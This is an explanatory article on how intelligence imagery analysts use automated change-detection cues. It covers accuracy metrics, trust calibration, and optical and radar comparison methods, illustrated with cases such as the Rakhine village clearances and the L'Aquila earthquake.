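# Automated change detection in satellite and aerial imagery: how intelligence analysts use machine cues and come to trust them

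## What a change cue is and why imagery agencies want one

Change detection means comparing images of the same place taken at different times to find what differs. Photointerpreters did this by eye during the Second World War, and analysts still do much of it that way. Software that compares images can send a cue, which is a signal that a person should look at a particular place or image. An imagery analyst, who is trained to interpret overhead images and report what they show, then judges what happened there and whether it matters.

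In the United States, the lead agency for this work is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which is both an intelligence agency and a support agency for the military. It produces geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, which is intelligence drawn from imagery and other data tied to places. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence is the community of US bodies that produce GEOINT. Its *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018) defines imagery analysis as converting information from images into intelligence about activities, objects and installations. For example, an analyst turns the information that forty trucks are beside a hangar into intelligence by concluding that the unit is packing up to leave. Comparing pixels alone is not enough to reach that conclusion.

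### The analyst, the baseline and the place to look

Interpreting images is only part of an imagery analyst's job. NGA's *GEOINT Professional Certification Imagery Analysis* (2025), an outline of what analysts must know for one of the agency's certificates, divides the subject into requesting new images (24 percent), researching older reports and other sources (25 percent), interpreting images (28 percent) and producing reports and graphics (23 percent). A change cue helps directly with interpretation, mostly with the first step of knowing which image to open. Eyesight still matters, and NGA's *Imagery Analyst* (2026), a job notice, requires 20/20 near vision, good colour discrimination, depth perception and a steady hand. It lists experience with computer vision as desirable but not required.

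An analyst can identify a change only by comparing an image with a baseline, which is either an earlier image or the normal pattern built from many. *A Study of Photointerpreter Performance in Change Discrimination* (Klingberg, Kraft and Elworth, 1963), a Boeing report for the US Air Force, gives two wartime examples. Three days before the invasion of Norway, a British Spitfire photographed the northern Axis ports. The interpreters had no earlier pictures for comparison and read the invasion preparations as "normal port activity". The Allies did have successive photographs of the V-1 flying bomb sites. They followed the buildup from one photograph to the next and bombed the sites just before the Germans planned to use them.

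At some sites, an analyst can spot an important change by comparing a new image with a single older one. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence illustrates change detection with satellite images of the Spratly Islands, where construction crews built islands from pumped sand over 25 months, and anyone can see the difference. A port is harder to assess because ships come and go every day and any two images will differ. The analyst has to know how busy the port usually is to tell whether a busy day is unusual. She is looking for relevant change, meaning change that matters to her question, rather than differences caused by shadow, season, viewing angle or routine activity.

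It also matters whether the analyst knows where to look. Monitoring means checking a known site for a known kind of activity, while searching means looking over a wide area for something new. At a panel discussion in September 2019, Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, presented a grid of known and unknown places against known and unknown activities. According to Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, she said that analysts may spend as much as half their time on known activities in known places and have less than ten percent left for unknown activities in unknown places. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covered the same panel, gives a more exact figure of 47 percent for monitoring, which Kalweit wanted to bring below 15.

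These estimates are seven years old and come from a manager who was arguing for automation, but they show what she hoped to gain from it. She told the panel that her analysts welcomed machine help with mundane monitoring, and Lopez mentions change detection as the sort of work they might hand over. The manager expected friction over using machines to interpret what an activity meant.

### One cue, from image to report

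Suppose an agency watches a military airfield, and a satellite photographs it one morning. The new image arrives with a record of its time, sensor and viewing angle. Software fetches a baseline, here a cloud-free image from three weeks earlier, and aligns the two so that the same patch of ground falls on the same pixels. It then compares them and produces a change mask, an overlay that marks the areas that differ and gives each a score. Most of the marked areas, where parked aircraft have moved or the grass has browned, score low. One strip north of the runway, 300 metres long, scores high. Its score is above the alert threshold, the level the operators have set for sending a cue, so the system sends one.

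The cue arrives in an analyst's queue with the coordinates, the two dates, the outline of the strip and the score. She opens both images and sees bare soil where there was grass, with vehicle tracks leading to it. Neither shadow nor the season can explain this, but a drainage trench could. She pulls up older images and earlier reports on the airfield, and learns that its owners added a taxiway two years ago and that the work began the same way.

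If the analyst rejects the cue, her rejection can help train the next version of the software, provided somebody records it. If she confirms it, she logs the earthworks in a database and writes a report that separates what she can see (300 metres of stripped ground) from what she thinks it is for. If the image is too coarse for her to tell a taxiway from a trench, she asks for a sharper one or one taken from another angle.

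Using a rough comparison to decide where to look more closely is an old idea. *Proposal for Development of Change-Detector Equipment* (1962), a contractor's bid that the CIA has since released, describes a "screening aid" that would find where two photographs differed and leave the interpretation to a human. Even pictures too poor to interpret in detail would reveal general areas of change, which later flights could photograph properly.

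In the airfield story, if the strip had scored just under the threshold, the system would not have sent a cue. The analyst would have spent her morning on something else, and nobody would have recorded a failure.

### Counting right and wrong cues

Suppose the same software compares 1,000 pairs of airfield images in a month, and 20 of those pairs contain a real, relevant change. The numbers are made up, but every evaluation of such a system has to fill the same four boxes.

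| | Relevant change | No relevant change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue sent | 16 hits | 49 false alarms | 65 |
| No cue sent | 4 misses | 931 correct rejections | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of real relevant changes that the system flags: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- The false alarm rate is the share of unchanged cases that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5 percent.
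- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real relevant changes: 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all cases in which a relevant change really occurred: 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent.

"Unchanged" here means without relevant change. If the airfield's staff repaint a hangar roof, the software correctly measures a difference in the pixels, but the cue counts as a false alarm because the analyst has no use for it.

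People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of cues that are false. A vendor can correctly quote a false alarm rate of 5 percent even when three in four of the analyst's cues are false, because the vendor divides the 49 false cues by the 980 unchanged pairs, while the analyst divides them by all 65 cues. The gap between the two figures widens as real changes become rarer.

Trust is the analyst's attitude to the system, while reliance is what she does with a cue, whether she checks it, skips it or accepts it unchecked. The two can differ. An analyst who has little trust in the software may still rely on it at the end of a long shift because she can't get through the queue any other way. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. A program may do well on desert airfields and badly on snowy ones, in which case no single level of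 trust is right for both.

### An old bottleneck

The shortage of photointerpreters is older than digital imagery. The bidder in the CIA document calculated that a satellite system photographing all of the Soviet Union and China every 30 days would produce at least 46,500 pictures a month, or 140,000 after allowing for cloud. It added that collection already exceeded processing capacity. This was a sales pitch, but Klingberg and colleagues described the same imbalance a year later. They wrote that cameras and the craft that carried them had advanced quickly, while almost nobody had studied how people get information out of the pictures. Projecting from the output of the first weather satellite and from published military needs, they estimated that the United States could collect enough photography to keep about 50,000 photointerpreters busy, far more than existed. This was an estimate of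 potential collection, not of an existing backlog. They did not think full automation was the immediate answer, and tested whether a better display would let briefly trained people take over part of the work.

Robert Cardillo, then NGA's director, said in a 2017 speech that working by hand through the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next 20 years would take eight million analysts (NGA, *GEOINT 2017 Symposium*, 2017). He also thought there might be a million times more geospatial data within five years. In April 2026, NGA's director, Lt. Gen. Michele H. Bredenkamp, gave a House subcommittee a more modest forecast, that the volume of data the agency ingests "will more than triple by fiscal year 2032" (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). Counted from 2026, that is growth of at least 20 percent a year, which is still far more than hiring is likely to match. Cardillo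 was talking about all geospatial data and Bredenkamp only about what NGA takes in, but hers is the better starting point for planning an analyst workforce.

Software already searches some of the imagery, but its output now needs sifting too. Whitworth (2025), speaking as NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, mentioned "the millions of detects we get a day". A detection here is a mark that a computer vision model has put on an object, such as a vehicle or an aircraft. It becomes a change cue only when a comparison with a baseline shows a difference. A person who spent one second on each detection would need about 278 hours to review a million. Whitworth's other figures, 290 petabytes in one company's cloud and 325 million unclassified images delivered to users in 2024, describe storage and distribution, so they are little help in estimating analysts'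 workload.

In June 2026, NGA asked industry for tools that can search for places where its Foundation GEOINT needs updating. Foundation GEOINT is the base layer of maps, charts, elevation data and place names on which other products rest. The call for commercial proposals, *Foundation GEOINT (FG) Change Detection (CD) Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)*, was posted on 23 June and stayed open into July. Washington Technology's *NGA wants ideas for automatically spotting changes in its geospatial data* (2026) explains that the office in charge handles hundreds of update requirements a year and also looks after products for more than 600 evacuation sites in 189 countries. Finding where something has changed enough to justify an update is still largely manual, case-by-case work. Tools for detecting change exist, but the user has to tell them where to look, so they suit monitoring rather than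 search.

Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*, reports that NGA wanted worldwide notices of change every quarter, covering changes as small as 100 square metres, with a location, date, source, extent and confidence score for each. NGA wanted to know where change had occurred and did not ask for software to identify what had changed. The Earth's land surface holds roughly 1.5 trillion plots of 100 square metres, so even a tiny false alarm rate would produce more false notices than people could review.

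The call is limited evidence. NGA had no funds available for the work when it published the call, which concerns maps rather than intelligence reporting. A quarterly update may be good enough for a harbour chart, but for the earthworks at the airfield it could come too late, after the concrete had set.

### Speed, coverage and consistency

Agencies expect cueing to save time, extend the area they can watch, and apply the same standard everywhere. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a public page about the agency's programmes, credits the object-recognition programme Maven with directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. In the airfield example, checking all 1,000 pairs at five minutes each takes 83 hours, while checking only the 65 cued pairs takes under five and a half. But the agency saves that time only if its analysts skip the other 935 pairs, which include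 four of the 20 real changes.

The value of wider coverage depends on what would happen without the software. In a wide-area search, often nobody would look at the images otherwise, so finding 16 of 20 changes is better than finding none, even with 49 false alarms. At a well-watched site, a person would have opened the image anyway and might have caught 19 of the 20. The same 80 percent hit rate can therefore be good enough for searching but too low for monitoring. This is somewhat at odds with Kalweit's wish to hand monitoring to machines first, although familiar sites have the richest baselines, so a program may well score better there.

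A program also applies the same rule to the thousandth pair of images as to the first, without getting tired. Its mistakes are just as consistent, so if it handles snow badly, it will fail at every snow-covered airfield on the same morning, whereas a tired analyst's misses are scattered.

NGA goes further and lists among Maven's successes that model accuracy improved to "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking. The page gives no figures, and the claim is about recognising objects, which is a different task from picking out relevant change. It also compares the model with a person, whereas agencies propose having a person work with cues. Testing that arrangement requires giving analysts images in which the real changes are already known, and counting what they find with and without the cues.

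## Preparing two images and measuring the difference

In the airfield example, the software fetched a baseline, aligned it with the new image and compared the two before the analyst saw anything. Each of those steps can create false changes or hide real ones. Subtracting one image from another shows every difference between them, including those caused by the sun, the air, the season and the camera. Most of the work is removing these differences before the comparison or recognising them afterwards.

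In *Multitemporal Analysis*, a training lecture for the European Space Agency, Bruzzone (2021) divides the causes of differences between images into two groups. The first covers the conditions under which a sensor takes the picture, such as haze, the type of sensor and the viewing angle. The second covers changes on the ground, such as plant growth, floods, earthquakes and construction. An analyst watching an airfield usually cares only about what people have built or moved.

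### Choosing the baseline

The most recent clear image is the obvious baseline because little else has had time to change, but it can hide slow work. If a quarry grows by two metres a week and each pixel is half a metre wide, images taken a week apart differ by a strip only four pixels across, which is easy to dismiss. Images taken a year apart show more than 100 metres of new digging. An image from the same date last year also has similar sunlight and vegetation, but the comparison includes a year of other changes.

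A baseline from the wrong season is easy to recognise on screen. Whole fields show as rectangles of change where crops have ripened or farmers have harvested them, and snow makes nearly everything except cleared roads appear changed. A cloud appears as a blob, with its shadow as a second blob to one side. A cloud in the baseline is worse than one in the new image because it produces a false change in the same place in every comparison until someone replaces the baseline.

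Software can also build a baseline from many images by taking the middle value, or median, at each pixel. A truck parked there in only three of 20 images then disappears from the baseline. But a median taken across several seasons may not look like the site on any actual day.

The baseline can also be a count, such as the number of fires detected in the same months of other years. *On the Detectability of Conflict* (Ren, Calef and colleagues, 2020) looked for signs of the 2017 attacks on Rohingya villages in northern Rakhine State, Myanmar. Satellites detect thousands of fires there every year because farmers burn their old fields between November and May, so the study compared only June to October of each year. It found 167 fire detections in those months of 2017. The only other year since 2012 with more than ten was 2012 itself, when there was also violence in the region.

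### Aligning the pair

Software aligns two images by finding points that appear in both, such as road junctions and building corners, then shifting, turning or stretching one image until the points line up. Specialists call this registration. Bruzzone considers it mandatory for every change detection method, but says it is generally imperfect because each image has its own small local distortions.

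Misaligning two images by a single pixel can produce more false change than the real change an analyst is looking for. In images with 0.5-metre pixels, a building 20 metres square covers 40 pixels by 40. If one image sits a pixel too far to the right, roof in one image overlaps ground in the other along two opposite walls. The comparison then marks 40 pixels along each wall, or 80 in all, although the building has not changed. That is twice as many as a newly parked vehicle, 5 metres by 2, would produce, and a town has hundreds of buildings. If the image is also one pixel too low, the count for each building rises to 158.

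The outlines of buildings and roads appear bright along one side and dark along the other, so the picture looks embossed. An analyst can recognise the fault because every building has its bright edge on the same side.

Tall buildings cause a different problem, because in an image taken at a slant the roof appears displaced from the foot of the building by the height times the tangent of the angle from vertical. For a building 30 metres high, that is about 5 metres at 10 degrees and 14 metres at 25 degrees. If the baseline has one angle and the new image the other, the roof moves by almost 9 metres, or 17 pixels, even when the ground lines up perfectly. Shifting the whole image can't fix this, since the roof and the street need different corrections. An accurate three-dimensional model of the scene can, but someone has to make it and keep it up to date. It is easier to choose a baseline with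 nearly the same viewing angle.

Sharper images make all this harder. A one-metre error spans two pixels in a half-metre image but a tenth of a pixel in a ten-metre one. *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information* (Gonthier, 2025), a review written for national mapping agencies, lists tilted views, shadow, misalignment and seasonal vegetation among the reasons very sharp images remain difficult.

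### Correcting brightness

The same concrete apron can look lighter in one image than in the other because the sun was higher or the air was clearer. Bruzzone describes two ways to correct for this. Absolute calibration uses a model of the atmosphere or measurements made on the ground to convert the camera's numbers into reflectance, the fraction of light the ground reflects. Relative calibration adjusts one image until its overall spread of light and dark matches the other's, without calculating the true reflectance.

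Relative calibration is simpler, but it assumes that most of the scene is unchanged. If snow has covered half the airfield, matching the two images overall will darken the snow and distort the half without snow. Calculating the correction only from surfaces that seldom change, such as old roofs and tarmac, helps prevent this. When the correction fails, large areas of the change image brighten or darken together, often with a visible boundary where two strips of imagery meet.

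No correction applied to the whole image will remove shadows. A hangar 10 metres high casts a shadow about 6 metres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and about 21 metres long when it is at 25 degrees. If the hangar's wall is 50 metres long and faces the sun directly, the extra shadow covers about 3,100 half-metre pixels, nearly 80 times as many as the vehicle. It looks like a dark slab attached to the building, and the slabs on different buildings all point the same way.

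### Subtracting one optical image from the other

The simplest measure is image differencing:

D = X₂ − X₁

Here X₁ is the value of a pixel in the baseline, X₂ is the value of the same pixel in the new image, and D is the difference. Software often adds a constant to D before displaying it, so that unchanged ground appears mid-grey, ground that has brightened appears white, and ground that has darkened appears black.

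Most satellite cameras record several spectral bands, which are separate ranges of wavelength such as green, red and near-infrared. Change vector analysis combines them by treating the differences in all the bands as one arrow and measuring its length:

ρ = √[ (X₂,₁ − X₁,₁)² + (X₂,₂ − X₁,₂)² + … + (X₂,B − X₁,B)² ]

The first subscript gives the date and the second gives the band. B is the number of bands, and ρ, the magnitude, is the total size of the change. The software marks a pixel as changed if ρ is above a chosen value.

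Suppose the strip at the airfield where bare soil replaced grass had reflectances in green, red and near-infrared of 8, 6 and 40 percent before and has 12, 18 and 25 percent now. The differences are 4, 12 and −15, and ρ is 19.6. Suppose also that a nearby patch of grass has merely fallen into shadow, and its reflectances have dropped from 8, 6 and 40 percent to 3, 2 and 10 percent. Its differences are −5, −4 and −30, and ρ is 30.7, so the shadow ranks above the earthworks if changes are ranked by magnitude alone.

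The direction of the arrow separates them. In the shadow all three bands fell, while on the stripped ground green and red rose and near-infrared fell, which is what happens when living plants disappear. Bruzzone measures direction as the angle α between the arrow of differences and a fixed reference arrow with equal parts of every band:

α = arccos[ (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_B) / (ρ√B) ]

D₁ to D_B are the differences in each band. The angle α is about 88 degrees for the stripped soil and 137 degrees for the shadow. Bruzzone used the direction of change to separate the spread of Lake Mulargia in Sardinia from a simulated burnt area added as a test, in a pair of Landsat satellite images taken in September 1995 and July 1996. Neither ρ nor α identifies what happened, because soil stripped for a taxiway has the same colour as soil stripped for a drain.

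### Why radar needs a ratio

A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. Each pixel's intensity is the strength of the echo, which depends on the shape, roughness and moisture of whatever is there. The image is covered in speckle, a grainy pattern that forms when many small echoes within each pixel reinforce or cancel each other. Speckle multiplies the true intensity, so bright areas fluctuate more than dark ones. Simply subtracting one image from another therefore picks out changes differently in bright and dark areas.

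Dividing one image by the other avoids this, and taking the logarithm makes the result easier to handle:

L = log(I₂ / I₁)

The log ratio is L = ln(I₂/I₁), where I₁ and I₂ are the intensities in the baseline and the new image. Suppose the intensity of a dark field rises from 10 to 20 and that of a bright rooftop from 1,000 to 1,100. Subtraction gives a change of 10 for the field and 100 for the rooftop, although the field has doubled and the rooftop has brightened by only 10%. L is 0.69 for the field and 0.10 for the rooftop. If the field's intensity had halved, L would be −0.69, the same size as for a doubling but with the opposite sign. The logarithm also turns speckle, which multiplies the intensity, into noise that is added to or subtracted from L.

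When a building goes up or comes down, this measure shows one patch brightening next to another that darkens. This happens because radar pulses that bounce off both the ground and a wall return strongly, while the building leaves a radar shadow behind it. Bruzzone looked for such pairs in Italian radar satellite images taken before and after the L'Aquila earthquake of April 2009. A coarse comparison of the whole area first picked out the places worth examining. In five areas with 1,400 buildings, the search then found 12 of the 15 collapsed buildings in the one-metre images, with two false alarms. The hit rate of 80 percent and precision of 86 percent are impressive given how rare the collapses were, although one more miss would have cut the hit rate by seven points.

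### Cleaning up the change mask

The raw mask usually contains scattered dots, broken outlines and a few solid patches. The simplest way to clean it is to delete small patches, but in the alignment example, deleting everything under 50 pixels would remove the parked vehicle along with the false edges.

Shape can help distinguish real change from false change when size does not. Salas, Boles and colleagues (2003), in *The perimeter/area ratio as an index of misregistration bias*, proposed dividing each patch's perimeter by its area, because poor alignment produces thin lines of false change. A false edge 40 pixels long and one pixel wide has a perimeter of 82 and a ratio of about 2. The vehicle has a perimeter of 28 and a ratio of 0.7. A new fence or trench is also thin, so an analyst looking for those can't use this rule.

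Other clean-up steps join fragments together. Dilation slightly enlarges every marked patch, while closing enlarges the patches and then shrinks them again, which fills gaps. Ehlers, Klonus and colleagues used both in *Automated Change Detection from High-Resolution Remote Sensing Images* (2010), which examined satellite images of Shangil Tobay, a village in Darfur that attackers had destroyed. They extracted the edges of buildings in each image, subtracted one set from the other and cleaned up the remainder. The result marked nearly all the changed buildings. A method that compared the images segment by segment also flagged vegetation and soil around the houses.

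In Port-au-Prince after the 2010 earthquake, none of the methods gave acceptable results alone. The city was more complex, many buildings had only partly collapsed, and the images were taken from different angles. When the methods were combined and given hand-drawn building outlines, they found all five damaged or destroyed buildings in a sample of 14, but also flagged two undamaged ones. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, and someone has to draw the outlines beforehand.

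Another method is to detect the unwanted changes separately and subtract them. Bruzzone did this for a pair of images of Trento, Italy, from October and July, building one map of shadow changes and another of likely alignment errors. False alarms fell from 5,005 pixels to 1,470. Missed changes fell less, from 9,924 pixels to 8,480. Overall accuracy rose only from 91 to 94 percent, but that figure is a poor measure of how much less clutter an analyst would have to look through.

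Saur and Krüger (2016), in *Change Detection in UAV Video Mosaics Combining a Feature Based Approach*, built tolerance for small shifts into the comparison itself. Working at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, they wanted to find vehicles that had arrived or left between two drone flights a few hours apart. Plain differencing compares each pixel with the one in exactly the same position. Their program searches a neighbourhood of 7 by 7 pixels in the other image for the closest match:

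D₁(x) = min |I₁(x) − I₂(x + s)|

D₂(x) = min |I₂(x) − I₁(x + s)|

D(x) = max[ D₁(x), D₂(x) ]

I₁ is the new image, I₂ is the old one, and x is a pixel's position. s is any shift within the neighbourhood, and "min" means keeping the smallest difference. The program searches in both directions because a small car that has arrived has no match in the old image, and one that has left has no match in the new image. The search removes the effect of any misalignment of less than four pixels, so the misaligned building from the earlier example would leave no mark. Final thresholding also removes objects only one or two pixels wide.

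The program then looks for corners, which vehicles have many of. Where corners are strong in the new image and much weaker in the old one, it marks a new object. Where the reverse is true, it marks a vanished object in a different colour. As the drone flies on, the same spot appears in many video frames, and the program counts how often it marks that spot. This filters out glitches and fast-moving cars, which rarely cause marks in the same place twice.

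The method works best on images taken from almost directly overhead, because it does not model tall structures. In a harbour scene filmed from a fixed position at different times of day, it also marked spotlights and lighting changes on the street and water. Saur and Krüger show example scenes but do not measure error rates, though a later user study tested the masks with people.

### Seeing disturbed ground with radar coherence

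A radar also records the phase of each echo, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle when it returns. *Coherent Change Detection* (Preiss and Stacy, 2006), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, explains why phase can reveal disturbances that do not visibly change the image's brightness.

A single pixel of bare ground contains many stones and clods that each send back a small echo. Each echo can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its strength and whose direction is its phase. The pixel's value is the sum of these arrows laid end to end. If nobody touches the ground and the radar returns to the same position, every arrow points the same way and the sum stays the same.

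Now suppose a truck drives across. Its tyres shift the stones by a centimetre or so. Many of these radars use a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, so pushing a stone 7.5 millimetres further from the radar adds 15 millimetres to the wave's round trip. That is half a wavelength, enough to point the arrow the opposite way. The arrows keep their lengths, so the average brightness along the track may hardly change, but the truck has scrambled their directions, so the new sum is largely unrelated to the old one.

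Coherence measures how well the two images agree in this sense:

γ = |Σ fₖgₖ∗| / √( Σ|fₖ|² × Σ|gₖ|² )

Here fₖ and gₖ are the values of pixel k in the first and second images, written as complex numbers, which hold both strength and phase. The star reverses the sign of the phase, the vertical bars give a number's size without its phase, and Σ is a sum over a small window of N pixels. Each product fₖgₖ∗ can be drawn as an arrow whose direction is the phase difference between the two dates. On undisturbed ground the arrows point roughly the same way, so their sum is long and γ is close to 1. The arrows along the truck's track point in all directions and mostly cancel, which brings γ close to 0.

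The window size is a compromise. With a single pixel, γ is always exactly 1, and with very few pixels the arrows on disturbed ground don't cancel fully. A large window mixes the track with the untouched ground beside it. European satellites with a resolution of 20 metres by 6 metres once detected large vehicles crossing grassland on Salisbury Plain in England, but Preiss and Stacy note that the coarse resolution limited what the satellites could detect.

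The viewing geometry has to be nearly the same on both passes because the distance each echo travels depends on the radar's position. From a different angle, the echoes add up differently even if nothing on the ground has moved, and if the two radar positions are too far apart, γ falls to zero everywhere. Software can correct small offsets by keeping only the part of the data that both passes share, but this makes the image less sharp. The images must be aligned to within about a tenth of a resolution cell, the smallest patch the radar can separate, whereas comparing brightness requires alignment only to within about one cell. In the simplest case, an error of a tenth of a cell reduces γ by 2 percent, half a cell reduces it by 36 percent and a whole cell reduces it to zero.

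Wind, rain and growth also move the arrows. Leaves and stems never return to quite the same position, so woodland looks disturbed on every pass. Rain between passes alters the soil and can hide a track by lowering coherence all around it. Smooth tarmac and radar shadows also have low coherence, because their echo is so weak that the receiver mostly records its own noise. When the echo is only as strong as the noise, γ can't exceed 0.5, even if the ground hasn't changed. In a coherence image, undisturbed ground is usually pale and a track is a thin dark line, but trees, water and shadows are dark as well.

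Preiss and Stacy tested the method from an aircraft, on patches of ground they disturbed with a rotary hoe and a lawn mower. With two hours between passes, the hoed ground did not show up in brightness, but coherence detected 30 percent of it at a threshold that falsely marked 1 in 55 undisturbed spots. In another trial, over different ground and with 24 hours between passes, brightness detected 42 percent and coherence 23 percent, with 1 in 20 undisturbed spots falsely marked. One likely reason is that even the undisturbed ground had lost much of its coherence by then, measuring about 0.45 compared with 0.62 in the two-hour trial.

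A third measure combines brightness and coherence to estimate whether a pair of pixels looks more like changed or unchanged ground. It detected 68 and 71 percent in the two trials at the same false alarm rates, but it needs estimates of what changed and unchanged ground look like in the scene. An agency that can measure both brightness and coherence should therefore use them together, especially since it can't know in advance how a disturbance will appear.

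Coherence is so sensitive that it can reveal very slight changes that are irrelevant to the analyst. In another test, with 12 minutes between passes, thin tracks appeared across a field, and Preiss and Stacy thought that sheep might have made them. The military is still interested in the method. Hagelberg, Andre and Finnis (2023), in *Polarimetrically augmented Coherent Change Detection three stage detector*, describe laboratory work for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which was considering a group of radar satellites that would work together. They give vehicle tracks as an example of what such comparisons can detect.

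### Cloud, darkness and ease of reading

Ordinary optical cameras need sunlight and a view free of cloud. Radar supplies its own illumination, and its pulses pass through cloud. Colin Koeniguer and Nicolas (2020), in *Change detection based on the coefficient of variation in SAR time-series*, describe radar as almost insensitive to cloud and independent of light.

If an optical satellite passes every two days but cloud spoils 60 percent of its images, the analyst gets a usable one every five days on average, and in a rainy season she may wait weeks. A radar satellite gives her a usable image on nearly every pass. But to measure coherence, she needs a second pass from almost the same position, so images from other angles do not shorten the wait.

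Optical images are much easier to read than radar images. A person with no training can recognise an aircraft in a sharp photograph, but the same aircraft may appear in a radar image as a cluster of bright dots. Tall buildings in radar images also appear to lean towards the sensor. Bruzzone adds that changes with quite different causes can look alike in radar, and that telling them apart requires a model of how the pulses bounce off each kind of object. An analyst who receives a radar cue will therefore often want an optical image to find out what changed.

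Many things can change in a single day. Bruzzone compared radar images of the port of Livorno from 23 and 24 April 2010, and the program counted 284 changed cars in the cargo terminal, against a reference count of 249. It also estimated the lengths of two cargo ships to within two metres. Nearly all the cars had presumably moved in the ordinary course of business, so few would count as relevant changes.

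### Village clearance in Rakhine

Ren and colleagues also used freely available radar images from Sentinel-1, a European satellite mission, to follow what happened to a Rohingya village after the attacks of August and September 2017. Crews had cleared the remains of burnt villages, and cloud often made optical monitoring impossible.

The researchers' baseline was the median of the images from 1 January to 1 September 2017, which smoothed out much of the speckle. They combined later images two at a time, calculated the log-ratio against the baseline and kept changes above 0.4. They then moved the two-image window forward and repeated the calculation, which gave a new result every five days on average. They chose the log-ratio because earlier work had shown that it could detect deforestation, and the village had consisted of thatched houses among palm trees.

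The first detection came on 20 January 2018, and by early March the marked area had reached about 1.3 square kilometres. It matched well with the bare ground visible in an optical image from 23 February. The burning months earlier seems not to have crossed the threshold, perhaps because trees and walls were still standing. A program of this kind would have detected the bulldozing promptly but missed the attack, which the fire detections did point to.

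The researchers then followed the building of a transit camp on the cleared land by looking for a rise in coherence, since concrete and metal stay still, unlike thatch and vegetation. With a simple threshold, they could track the construction through cloud, but they also got false positives elsewhere in the scene. Measuring a change in coherence takes two pairs of images, one for each period, so the result comes later than with the log-ratio.

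This is good evidence that free radar data can date the clearance of a village under cloud. It is weaker evidence that the data can be used to search for cleared villages, because the researchers knew where the village was and roughly when to look, and they reported no hit rate or false alarm rate. Nobody can tell from one village how many farms, logging sites and flooded fields the same threshold of 0.4 would have flagged across the rest of Rakhine. The threshold is also hard to reuse in other software, because 0.4 means a change by a factor of 1.5 with natural logarithms and 2.5 with base-ten logarithms.

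### Using a long series of images

With dozens of radar images of one place, an analyst can ask how much each pixel varies over time instead of comparing two dates. Colin Koeniguer and Nicolas measure this with the coefficient of variation:

CV = σ / μ

For one pixel, μ is the average strength (amplitude) of its echo over all the dates, and σ is the standard deviation, or how far the individual values spread around that average. A solid metal structure that never moves has a CV close to 0. Stable natural ground has a higher CV because of speckle, but in theory it is the same for bright and dark ground. For one standard type of Sentinel-1 image, this CV is about 0.23. The uncertainty in a pixel's CV shrinks with more images and is about 0.03 with 25.

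If a barge moors at one spot on one of 25 dates and makes the echo there five times as strong, the CV of that pixel rises to about 0.70, far outside the normal range. A comparison of two dates would catch the barge only if it was moored there on one of them.

An analyst cannot tell from a high CV alone when the change happened or what kind it was. Construction produces a lasting rise or fall, vehicles produce isolated spikes, vegetation follows the seasons, and crops fluctuate with the weather and their stage of growth. Colin Koeniguer and Nicolas propose further measures to pick out long events, such as building work, and single appearances, such as that of a vehicle. All of these measures are calculated from a complete series of past images, so they are better suited to learning which parts of a site are normally busy than to urgent cues.

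### Matching the method to the question

Gonthier observes that researchers have studied change detection extensively since the 1990s, but with few significant effects on operations. The simple methods need good images and someone who knows what to look for. Neural networks can learn the comparison from examples, but haze, shadow and leaning buildings affect their input too. The choice of method still depends on what the analyst wants to know.

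| Question | Suitable method | Main causes of false or missed change |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone cleared ground or built something under clear skies? | Optical differencing or change vector analysis | Shadow, season, snow, leaning buildings |
| Have vehicles arrived or left between two drone flights? | Neighbourhood search with separate marks for new and vanished objects | Slanted views, tall structures, changes in lighting |
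| Has someone cleared a village, or have buildings collapsed, under cloud? | Radar log-ratio | Speckle, flooding, farming |
| Has anyone driven across bare ground since the last pass? | Radar coherence, together with brightness | Rain, wind, vegetation, a different viewing position |
| Which parts of a port are busy over a year? | Coefficient of variation over many radar images | Crops and seasonal growth; no date for the change |

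## Finding relevant change with trained models

Construction is recognisable from the order in which its signs appear over months or years, since a single sign can have other explanations. Green ground that has turned to bare soil may be a building site, a ploughed field or the work of a logging crew. According to an article on Space Today, software could find every dump truck in an area, but dump trucks also travel on highways and park on their owners' driveways.

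In one US research programme, a new row of townhouses counts as a relevant change but a new street of detached houses does not, although both begin with bulldozers on bare ground. Nobody can derive that distinction from brightness values, so people have to give a model examples of relevant and irrelevant changes.

### Learning from labelled examples

A typical training example is a pair of images with a mask on which a person has outlined the relevant changes. A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and at first its masks are close to random. For each pixel it produces a probability p that a relevant change has occurred. The training program compares p with the person's label and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

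loss = −ln p, if the label is "changed"

loss = −ln(1 − p), if the label is "unchanged"

Suppose a hangar's winter shadow falls on grass that the labeller marked as unchanged, and the network gives it a p of 0.9. The loss is 2.3, whereas a p of 0.1 would have given a loss of 0.1. The program works out how each weight affected the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many thousands of such corrections, the network gives low probabilities of change to dark shapes attached to buildings, without anyone writing a rule about shadows.

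The network learns to ignore only the kinds of irrelevant change that appear in its labelled pairs. If all the pairs come from summer, it will not have learned to ignore snow. If the later image in every pair was taken in winter and shows new buildings, the network can also reduce its loss by treating bare trees as a sign of construction. To prevent this, the training set needs winter images without new buildings and summer images with them.

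### Comparing two images with shared weights

A Siamese network passes two images through the same weights and compares the results. In *Remote Sensing SpatioTemporal Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues credit Daudt, Le Saux and Boulch with bringing the design into change detection by using fully convolutional networks, which produce a whole change mask at once.

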